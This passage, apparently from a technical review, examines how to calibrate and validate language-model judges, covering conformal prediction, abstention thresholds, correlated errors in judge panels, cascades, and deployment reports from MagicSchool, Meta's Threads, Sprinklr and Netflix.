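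*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared the two methods and more than a dozen others on five datasets with human ratings from 1 to 5. The main judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. The distribution gap in the table is how far the scores would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of human ratings. The values are medians over datasets, criteria and judges. The first row is inferred from the improvements reported in the paper.

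| Scores | Average error | Distribution gap | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |

Both methods reduced the error on individual answers by about the same amount, but isotonic regression made the overall distribution slightly worse. Neither method can improve the judge's ordering.

Labels beyond the first few hundred reduced error only slightly. For quantile matching and the other methods that update as labels arrive, stopping after 200 labels gave about the same error as using the whole labelled pool, and stopping after 100 was about 2% worse. Methods that fit all the labels at once, such as isotonic regression, improved by only 4.3% on average when they had the whole pool instead of a tenth of it. Judging by the dataset sizes, a tenth is roughly 60 to 170 labels for each judge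 and criterion. On BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own scoring guide, no method reached the standard set on the other datasets, however many labels it had.

Quantile matching is better suited to reproducing a distribution than to deciding which answers to release, because it ignores which human rating belongs to which answer. If the judge in the example had scored answers at random, the method would still turn the top 30% into 5s and give the right pass rate, but humans would have rated only 30% of those answers 5. Isotonic regression would give every answer about 4.1, correctly showing that the scores carry no information. The useful number for deciding which answers to release is the share of acceptable answers at each judge score, here two thirds at a score of 4.

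*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) uses isotonic regression to adjust the scores of three language-model judges that rated diagnoses more strictly than an expert panel. The researchers fitted a separate curve for each judge and each type of score, using 330 expert evaluations. The judges then agreed much more closely with one another. This is weak evidence that their verdicts improved, because fitting all three judges to the same expert ratings pulls their scores together even if they make different mistakes.

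### A range of scores instead of one

Conformal prediction turns a judge's score into a set of scores that contains the human rating at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Collect n labelled answers and compute the distance between the judge's score and the human rating for each.
2. Sort the distances and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the share of misses allowed. This is the cut-off.
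3. For a new answer, output every score within the cut-off of the judge's score.

Suppose there are 19 labelled answers and α is 0.1. The judge is exactly right on nine, one point off on nine and two points off on one. The position is 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18, and the 18th smallest distance is 1. A new score of 3 therefore becomes the set {2, 3, 4}.

This works because, when a new answer comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest is therefore at least 18/20. This holds whatever the shape of the errors and however bad the judge is, although a poor judge produces wide sets.

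The 90% is an average over all answers. If 90% of answers are easy and their sets contain the human rating 97% of the time, the overall rate is still 90% even if the sets for the hard answers contain it only 27% of the time.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (ICML, 2026), Gupta and Kumar tried this on SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people rated from 1 to 5. They used 240 summaries, half to set the cut-off and half for testing, and repeated the split 20 times. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral-Small-3.1.

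The target was 90%, and the sets contained the human rating at least 92.8% of the time for every judge and criterion. But many sets were too wide to be useful. The average set held about 3 of the 5 possible scores for relevance and, depending on the judge, between 3 and 4.5 for coherence. For fluency and factual consistency, it held between 4.5 and 5.

A consistent bias can widen a judge's sets even when its scores are informative. A judge that scores every answer exactly two points too low has a cut-off of 2, so a score of 3 produces a set covering the full scale from 1 to 5. Adding two points to each score first would shrink every set to a single correct score. It therefore makes sense to recalibrate before computing the cut-off, using separate labels for each step.

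### Does a wide set mark a difficult answer?

Gupta and Kumar propose using the width of the set to flag individual summaries that the judge may have scored wrongly. Across all judges and criteria, width had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the judge's actual error. Within a single criterion the correlation was much lower: 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. Most of the overall correlation therefore reflects differences between criteria, since criteria with large errors get large cut-offs and so wide sets.

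We can learn little about a particular summary from the width of its set, because every summary has the same cut-off for a given judge and criterion. The widths differ only because the scale stops at 1 and 5. With a cut-off of 1, a judge's score of 1 or 5 gives a set of two scores, and any other score gives a set of three. Gupta and Kumar suggest accepting a score when its set has at most two members, which here means accepting every 1 and 5 and no other score.

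They also found that different judges tended to produce wide sets for the same summaries, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.38 on three of the four criteria, and took this as evidence that width measures difficulty. But judges that give extreme scores to the same summaries would produce the same correlation. For width to be more informative, the cut-off would need to vary between answers. One way to do this, which they mention as future work, is to include the judge's own token probabilities in the distance measure.

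The same study looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C and C to A. If the summaries have a true order, at least one of those preferences must be wrong, so a cycle can serve as a warning without any labels. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed cycles, but 33% to 67% of documents had at least one, depending on the judge and criterion. Much of this difference arises because each document had eight summaries and therefore 56 triples. At a 1% rate, 43% of documents would contain a cycle if cycles occurred independently.

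Cycles were much more common for a few documents. For one, 30% of Mistral's triples formed cycles, more than the 25% that random choices would give. Reversing the fewest preferences needed to remove all cycles did not reliably bring the rankings closer to the human ones. So cycles may help a team choose documents for a person to check, but they don't show which preference to change.

### Judge, search the web or abstain

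Another approach is to accept a verdict only when the judge's confidence reaches a threshold set for a target error rate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) presents such a system for judging factual answers without a reference answer.

The judge reads a question and an answer and replies "True" or "False". If p is the probability of "True", the uncertainty score is the entropy,

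U = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

With natural logarithms, the entropy U is 0.20 when p is 0.95 and 0.67 when p is 0.6. It reaches its maximum of 0.69 at p = 0.5. Here U only ranks the verdicts, so p doesn't have to be calibrated.

The method uses labelled answers to set the threshold. For each possible threshold, it counts how many verdicts would be accepted and how many of those are wrong. The observed error rate could be low by luck, so the method computes the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true rate. This is the highest error rate at which so few errors would still occur at least 5% of the time.

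Suppose the target error rate is 10%. One threshold accepts 200 verdicts, of which 12 are wrong. The observed error rate is 6% and the upper limit is 9.6%, so this threshold qualifies. A looser threshold accepts 260 verdicts, of which 20 are wrong. The observed rate is 7.7%, but the upper limit is 11%, so this threshold does not qualify. Because the upper limit must meet the target, strict targets need many labels. Even with no errors, it takes 29 accepted verdicts to support a 10% target and 59 to support a 5% target.

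When the judge's uncertainty score is too high, the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again. If the new score exceeds a second threshold, the system abstains and marks the answer for human review. No person reviewed these answers in the experiments, so the results cover only the automatic part.

The tests used 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. Each of 100 random splits used half the questions to set the thresholds and the other half for testing. One of the datasets, HotpotQA, has questions that require combining several facts. The table shows the share of verdicts accepted when Qwen3-14B judged answers from Qwen3-8B.

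| Target error rate | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 19% | 2% | 0% |
| 10% | 78% | 89% | 26% | 5% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 81% |
| 20%, without searching | 87% | 15% | 35% | 14% |

Searching made the system far more useful, mainly because it made the judge more accurate. On PopQA, Qwen3-14B's accuracy as a judge rose from 65% to 88%, so the system could accept all of its verdicts and still keep errors below the 20% target. The uncertainty score matters more at stricter targets, where the system often accepted very few verdicts. Stronger answers were also harder to judge. When the answers came from Llama-3.1-70B, the system accepted at most 53% of any judge's verdicts on HotpotQA at a 20% error target.

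### What the guarantee covers

The average error rate among accepted verdicts was at or below the target in every setting. The formal guarantee is narrower and applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. With at least 95% probability over the random draw of labelled answers, the true error rate among verdicts accepted under those thresholds is no higher than the calculated limit.

The error rate is an average over all accepted verdicts, whether made with or without searching, so it doesn't apply to each verdict or topic. If 900 accepted verdicts have a 2% error rate and another 100 have a 50% error rate, the overall rate is 6.8%, which meets a 10% target. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many answers the system leaves for a person.

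The upper limit also assumes that the thresholds were fixed in advance. In practice the system tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the one that accepts the most verdicts, so the chosen pair's low error count may be due to luck. Badshah and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs. With 1,000 labelled answers there can be a million pairs, and meeting a 10% target then requires about 160 accepted verdicts without an error instead of 29. A less demanding option is to choose the thresholds on one half of the labels and compute the upper limit on the other half.

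The judge's error rate below a given uncertainty, measured on the labelled answers, can be relied on for new answers only if they come from the same distribution. Badshah and colleagues advise collecting new labels whenever the task, the judge or the model that writes the answers changes.

They did test one kind of change by repeating the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA three months later. On average, well under half of the pages found in either search appeared in both. The old thresholds still kept the error rate below every target. On HotpotQA with a 20% target, Qwen3-8B's error rate stayed at 18% and the share of verdicts accepted fell from 74% to 72%. The questions and answers were the same, so this shows only that the thresholds still worked when the search results changed.

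The labels came from a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with reference answers. The guarantee therefore limits disagreement with that model's labels. A team would need human labels to get the same guarantee about disagreement with people.

### When a majority is no safer

Agreement between several judges is another possible sign that a verdict can be trusted. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of answers, the majority is wrong on 10.4% when their errors are independent, but on 20% when they are all wrong on the same answers. A panel can also be worse than its best member. Suppose one judge is wrong on 10% of answers, and two others always give the same verdict as each other and are wrong on 25%. Those two always form a majority, so the panel is wrong on 25%.

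Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the MNLI and SNLI tests, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more likely explanation of a story. Each test had 1,000 items, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 people.

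| Test | Panel majority | Best single judge | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | about 94% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | about 92% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | about 96% |

The average correlation between the judges' errors on MNLI was 0.39. Nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, by the formula used earlier. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or using a standard statistical model of unreliable raters, closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and expected accuracy. The comparison slightly favors the best single judge, because Kohli used the same labels to choose that judge and to measure its accuracy.

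Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681 items, the majority was right only 63% of the time. A team could therefore accept unanimous verdicts and send the rest to a person, but it would need labels to learn that unanimous verdicts are right about 91% of the time, rather than the 99.99% expected if the judges were independent.

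Shared errors are hard to find without outside information. Suppose every judge gives higher scores to better answers and also to longer ones. The judges will agree, but you can't tell from their scores alone how much of the agreement comes from quality. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that in a simple model of this situation, even unlimited scores can't separate the effect of quality from that of length.

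Shin and Sala's remedy is to rewrite some answers so that only a surface feature, such as length or formatting, changes. If padding an answer raises its score from 4 to 5, the extra point can't come from better content. The method measures these shifts for all the judges, then reduces the part of their scores that varies in the same way. Shin and Sala tested it on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small open models. It beat the best existing method on 11 of the 12 datasets. It reduced the average error by 26.8% on one set of ratings, but by only 2% to 5% on the other five. On yes-or-no and preference tasks, the largest gain in accuracy was 5.3 percentage points. The method corrects only the features someone has thought to vary, and it assumes that the rewrites leave quality unchanged.

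A panel can also have different members for different answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained a separate program for each of ten judges. Each program uses features such as length, readability and topic to predict whether its judge's score will be close to an expert's. For each answer, their system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. Its scores correlated better with human ratings than those of single judges or fixed panels. The training and test items came from the same datasets, so the predictions could be much worse on new kinds of text.

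### Each added judge needs more labels

In principle, the most flexible way to use a panel is to look up each combination of verdicts in a table of labelled examples. If judges A and B accept an answer and C rejects it, the table gives the share of answers with those verdicts that were good. This can capture patterns that a vote misses, such as a judge whose acceptance matters only when another judge rejects the answer.

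However, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of judges. If each judge can answer "first", "second" or "tie", two judges have 9 possible combinations and seven have 2,187. With ratings from 1 to 5, seven judges have 78,125. Many combinations never occur because judges often agree, but the rarer ones may have only one or two labels, or none. A weighted sum of the verdicts requires estimating only about one number per judge.

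*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compares tables with simpler methods, such as averages and weighted sums, using seven judges, four datasets and between 20 and 800 labels for fitting. The simpler methods had a lower mean squared error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The best tables usually used only two to four of the seven judges. Ordering the judges and choosing between methods required another 200 to 600 labels per dataset, beyond those used for fitting.

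The table performed best in an artificial test where the right label depended on the pattern of six verdicts and no single verdict was informative. Its error fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 with enough labels to cover every combination. The real datasets showed little sign of such patterns. A team with a few hundred labels should therefore start with a weighted sum and add a judge only if it improves results on labels not used for fitting.

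### From a cheap judge to an expensive one

A cascade saves money by having a cheap judge read every answer. It keeps the cheap judge's confident verdicts and passes the rest to a more expensive judge. Compared with using the expensive judge for everything, the change in accuracy depends only on the verdicts it keeps:

change = share where only the cheap judge is right − share where only the expensive judge is right.

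Suppose the cascade keeps 600 of the cheap judge's 1,000 verdicts and sends the rest to the expensive judge. If only the cheap judge is right on 20 of those 600 and only the expensive judge is right on 15, the cascade is 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the expensive judge alone. When the two judges make mostly the same mistakes, both numbers are small and the cascade can hardly improve accuracy.

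In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested cascades that start with a decision model, either Jev or Perplexity's Decider, and have GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the next stage. The judges checked student answers, essays, chatbot replies and dialogues against written criteria. The nine test sets contained 5,003 judgments in total.

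The decision models were often good substitutes for the language models. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, but when they judged one criterion at a time, they were significantly more accurate than Jev in only 4 of 27 comparisons and less accurate in 4. On six of the seven test sets with graded scales, Jev's confidence also tended to be higher for its right verdicts than for its wrong ones, though only modestly (AUROC 0.57 to 0.70).

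Even so, cascades added little accuracy. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the best cascade from Jev to one of these three models beat the best single judge by 1.5 points, and six of the nine cascades did worse than the best single judge. Choosing the threshold using the right answers and trying other ways of running the language models raised the largest gain to only 2.7 points. Cascades did more to reduce cost. On seven of the nine test sets, a cascade matched the best language model for less than half its cost.

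The judges' shared errors explain the small gains. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven graded test sets and looked at how the three language models had judged the same items. The models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of cases. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often they gave that answer to other items with the same label. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. A cascade keeps these confident verdicts instead of sending them to the next judge, but the next judge would rarely have corrected them.

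On all seven graded test sets, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.66 among Jev and the language models but 0.31 between them and the labels. On learner essays, the averages were 0.38 and 0.18. The version of kappa used here gives more weight to large disagreements.

Some of this gap may come from the labels. Jev made 72 confident errors on items with several raters, and in 62 of those cases the raters disagreed with each other. The judges also read criteria that the researchers had written, while the raters had followed each dataset's own instructions. On six of the seven graded sets, Jev and the language models all gave lower scores on average than people did, which could happen if the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Whatever the cause, a second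 judge's agreement is poor evidence that a person would agree. Before paying for a second judge, a team can run it on the labelled items that the first one got wrong and count how many it gets right.

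## Reports from judges in everyday use

Organisations often use judges to look for failures that are rare in live traffic, so even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flags are wrong. Suppose 100 of a million messages are bad (one in 10,000) and a judge flags all 100. The table shows the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) at different false-alarm rates (the share of good messages it flags).

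| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 100 | 91% |

This applies the counting used in the base-rate correction of a probability to verdicts. Accuracy hides the problem because the judge in the first row is correct on about 99% of the messages, while a judge that never flags anything is correct on about 99.99%. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide from Google, therefore advises teams to treat failure as the class to detect.

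Small tests can't show that a false-alarm rate is low enough. If a judge passes all n good messages in a test, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 good messages with no false alarms.

### False alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, such as lesson planners and student chatbots. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the 21 judges, or "evaluators", that check these tools' output. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's distress, making a factual error or stopping mid-sentence. A flag sends the case to an analyst but doesn't block the message.

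Over six months, the evaluators made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. A second language model re-examined those failures and confirmed 8,400 of them (6%). Some of those may have been false alarms too, since judges share errors. In one incident, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate to be sure the answers had not become worse.

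The team made three kinds of change:

- **Unanimous panels.** Most evaluators now run the same judge three to five times and raise a flag only if every run reports a failure. They stop at the first pass, so most cases still cost about one run.
- **Different judge models.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 now runs 12 evaluators, mostly for tone, writing and teaching quality. GPT-5.4 runs eight, including those for mathematics and broken formatting, and Claude Haiku 4.5 runs one.
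- **Softer rubrics.** Many evaluators now pass anything that is a matter of judgement, or ignore a fault that affects only a small part of the answer. The old rubric for excessive praise could flag an answer for three praising phrases close together, even if it also gave useful corrections. The new one requires at least five, and they must visibly crowd out the teaching.

Requiring a panel of runs to be unanimous removes false alarms only if those false alarms vary between runs. If a judge wrongly flags an answer in 10% of independent runs, three runs will all flag it 0.1% of the time. For three evaluators, moving from one run to three with the same rubric reduced flags by only about 40%, so most of their flags were repeatable. Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubric changes helped most, but they often made several changes at once and can't separate the effects.

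### From 0.6% to 49% correct

The team measured the result by running the old and new evaluators on 2,482 invented cases. The prompts were designed to provoke failures, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| False alarms | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The team dismissed many of the old flags using fixed rules, but a person read all 88 new ones. This difference in checking can't explain most of the improvement, because even if the rules had wrongly dismissed 100 real failures, the old precision would have been only 3%.

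However, the improvement is uneven. Of the 43 correct flags, 30 were for cut-off or malformed answers. The other 19 evaluators raised 58 flags, of which 13 were correct, a precision of 22%.

Precision could be much lower on live traffic, where real failures are rarer. If they were ten times rarer and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would fall from 49% to about 9%. Ordinary messages may cause fewer false alarms than these difficult cases, but Rohlfs and colleagues don't report the new evaluators' precision on live traffic. They also chose the new settings using the same 2,482 cases they tested them on, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new cases.

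### Checking for the worst failures

An evaluator can avoid false alarms by never flagging anything, so the team also built a set of 570 severe failures. In one, a student mentions thinking about self-harm in the middle of an essay, and the AI comments only on the essay. Each new evaluator caught every case meant for it. Eight of the old evaluators missed some, including the mathematics evaluator, which caught only 73%.

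This is good evidence that the evaluators still catch obvious failures after the changes, but weak evidence about failures in general. All 570 cases are synthetic, and some evaluators were tested on only 12. Catching 12 out of 12 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. For the most serious categories, the team also rejected any setting that missed a case in this set. For most categories, the team kept only cases that several language models had also recognised as failures, which leaves out the severe failures that judges tend to miss.

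Moderate failures are the most likely to be missed, and the study doesn't measure how many are. If each run has an 80% chance of catching a failure, five independent runs will all catch it only 33% of the time. MagicSchool records split verdicts in a lower-priority list. Rohlfs and colleagues say the unanimity rule would be unsuitable for a system that blocks messages in real time.

Five other evaluators, four of which checked whether an answer followed its instructions, still flagged between 2% and 21% of the benchmark. They had to check long lists of instructions that changed with each conversation. The team now prefers to build a separate evaluator for each important instruction. Liao and colleagues found that long lists of rules usually made judges more lenient, so a long list may cause too many flags in one system and too few in another.

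### Validating the whole set-up

Dear Algo is a feature of Meta's social network Threads that lets people ask for "more NBA news" or "less politics" in their feed. In *Dear Algo*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the feature's judge, which labels a post as relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant to a request. They treat the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, sampling settings and threshold as one instrument, so a test of the judge applies only to that combination.

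MagicSchool's vendor upgrade shows that replacing the judge can change a score even when the answers stay the same, and Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) give the same warning in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Scale, a company that tests AI systems, reports in *smoothing out llm variance* that the results of an identical test changed by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. A simple safeguard is to have the judge regularly score the same stored answers. If those scores change by more than the usual variation between runs, the judge has probably changed.

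Wang and colleagues had people check 296 of the judge's verdicts from one week in July 2026. Of the 89 posts that the judge called relevant, people agreed on 84 (a precision of 94.4%) and called the other five partly relevant. But the initial raters all gave the same label to only 118 of the 300 posts first sampled. Two other ways of combining their ratings gave precisions of 86% and 88%.

The audit also included posts that the judge had not called relevant. Of the 176 sampled posts that people considered relevant, the judge had called only 84 (48%) relevant. That share is misleadingly low because the sample deliberately overrepresented the two rarer labels. Weighting each label by its frequency in the logs raises it to about 76%.

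The same weighting implies that about 82% of all logged posts were relevant, so accepting everything would have given a precision of 82%. The judge accepted about 76% of the relevant posts and 21% of the others. If those rates held but only half the posts were relevant, its precision would fall from 94% to about 78%. A precision measured in one week can therefore become wrong if the share of relevant posts changes, even if the judge stays the same.

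Wang and colleagues follow their own rule when they use the judge differently, to compare two ways of finding posts. They counted how many of 20 places held a post with a numerical score of at least 0.8. The people had checked only the three labels, not the scores, so the paper calls these posts "judge-qualified" rather than relevant. The newer method filled 7.7 places and the older one 6.6. With a threshold of 1.0, the counts fell to 5.0 and 4.0. The newer method stayed ahead, but the counts depended heavily on the threshold.

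### When a simple correction fails

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), a study from the customer-service software company Sprinklr, compared judges with human raters on 242 conversations between customers and voice agents. These were probably test conversations rather than live calls, because the study uses the measures and set-ups of a benchmark introduced in *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026). The table gives average scores for four of the measures.

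| Measure | Retail, people | Retail, GPT-4.1 | Telecom, people | Telecom, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns needed as a share of turns taken | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Customer repetitions and corrections | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Share of confirmation requests that were necessary | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Share of irreversible actions the customer had confirmed | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.20 |

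For repetitions and corrections, halving GPT-4.1's score brings its average close to the human one in both industries. For necessary confirmations, GPT-4.1 scores too high in retail and too low in telecom, so no single factor corrects both. For irreversible actions, matching the human average in telecom means multiplying GPT-4.1's score by about five, which would turn its retail score of 0.51 into an impossible 2.6. All three human raters gave high scores on this measure in telecom, so the gap doesn't come from one unusual rater.

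Singh and colleagues conclude that a linear correction for each measure is reasonable in retail but doubtful in telecom. They base this on the correlation between human and judge averages across ten measures, which was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5 in retail, but only 0.30 and 0.59 in telecom. One measure, a count of turns, has much larger values than the rest and inflates the retail correlations, which fall to about 0.70 and 0.76 without it.

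A correlation across measures also can't show whether a judge gives better conversations higher scores on any one measure. Singh and colleagues didn't test a correction on new conversations, which a team would need to do before using one.

### Google's advice on auditing judges

Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports on guidance Google issued in October. Google recommends running the judge repeatedly on the same output, comparing it with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, and using several judges. Each judge can assess one criterion, or at least two models can assess the same output.

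The second step deals with rare failures. In the opening example with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the judge agrees with the correct verdict 99% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa is 0.02, close to the 0 that a judge would get by never flagging anything.

The other two steps miss repeated and shared errors. Google suggests that comparing models can reveal, without immediate human review, that evaluations are getting worse, but this works only when the models start to disagree, as they did on most of MagicSchool's flags.

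### Missing labels, selective publication and changing traffic

Reports from deployed systems can reveal problems that a laboratory test with a fixed model and fixed questions would miss, such as an overnight vendor upgrade or more flags than the analysts can review. Their main weakness is that people rarely label what the judge lets through. MagicSchool's second model examined the 140,000 reported failures but none of the roughly 2.4 million passes. If 0.5% of those passes were real failures, the evaluators missed about 12,000, more than the 8,400 failures that the second model confirmed.

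Missing labels can also distort a comparison. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned posts to two ways of filling the feed, one of which used a language model to reorder them. Among the posts the judge labelled, 2.8% were irrelevant with reordering and 4.8% without. But the judge had labelled 78% of the posts with reordering and only 61% of those without. Under extreme assumptions about the unlabelled posts, either method could have been better.

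Companies also choose what to publish, and they have little reason to describe a judge they abandoned. Company employees helped write the reports from MagicSchool, Meta and Sprinklr. MagicSchool withholds its full rubrics, and Meta withholds its prompt and model version, so outsiders can't repeat either test. Netflix uses a judge to screen AI-written explanations of its recommendations but has published no figures for how much this helps, according to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of a Netflix engineering post.

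To deal with changing conditions, Netflix has people re-score about 300 explanations a week, and the team adjusts the judge if its verdicts drift from the human scores. If the 300 are a random sample and the judge agrees with people 90% of the time, the weekly agreement rate has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, which is small enough to notice a large change in common errors. But a failure that occurs once in 10,000 explanations would appear in the sample only about once every 33 weeks.
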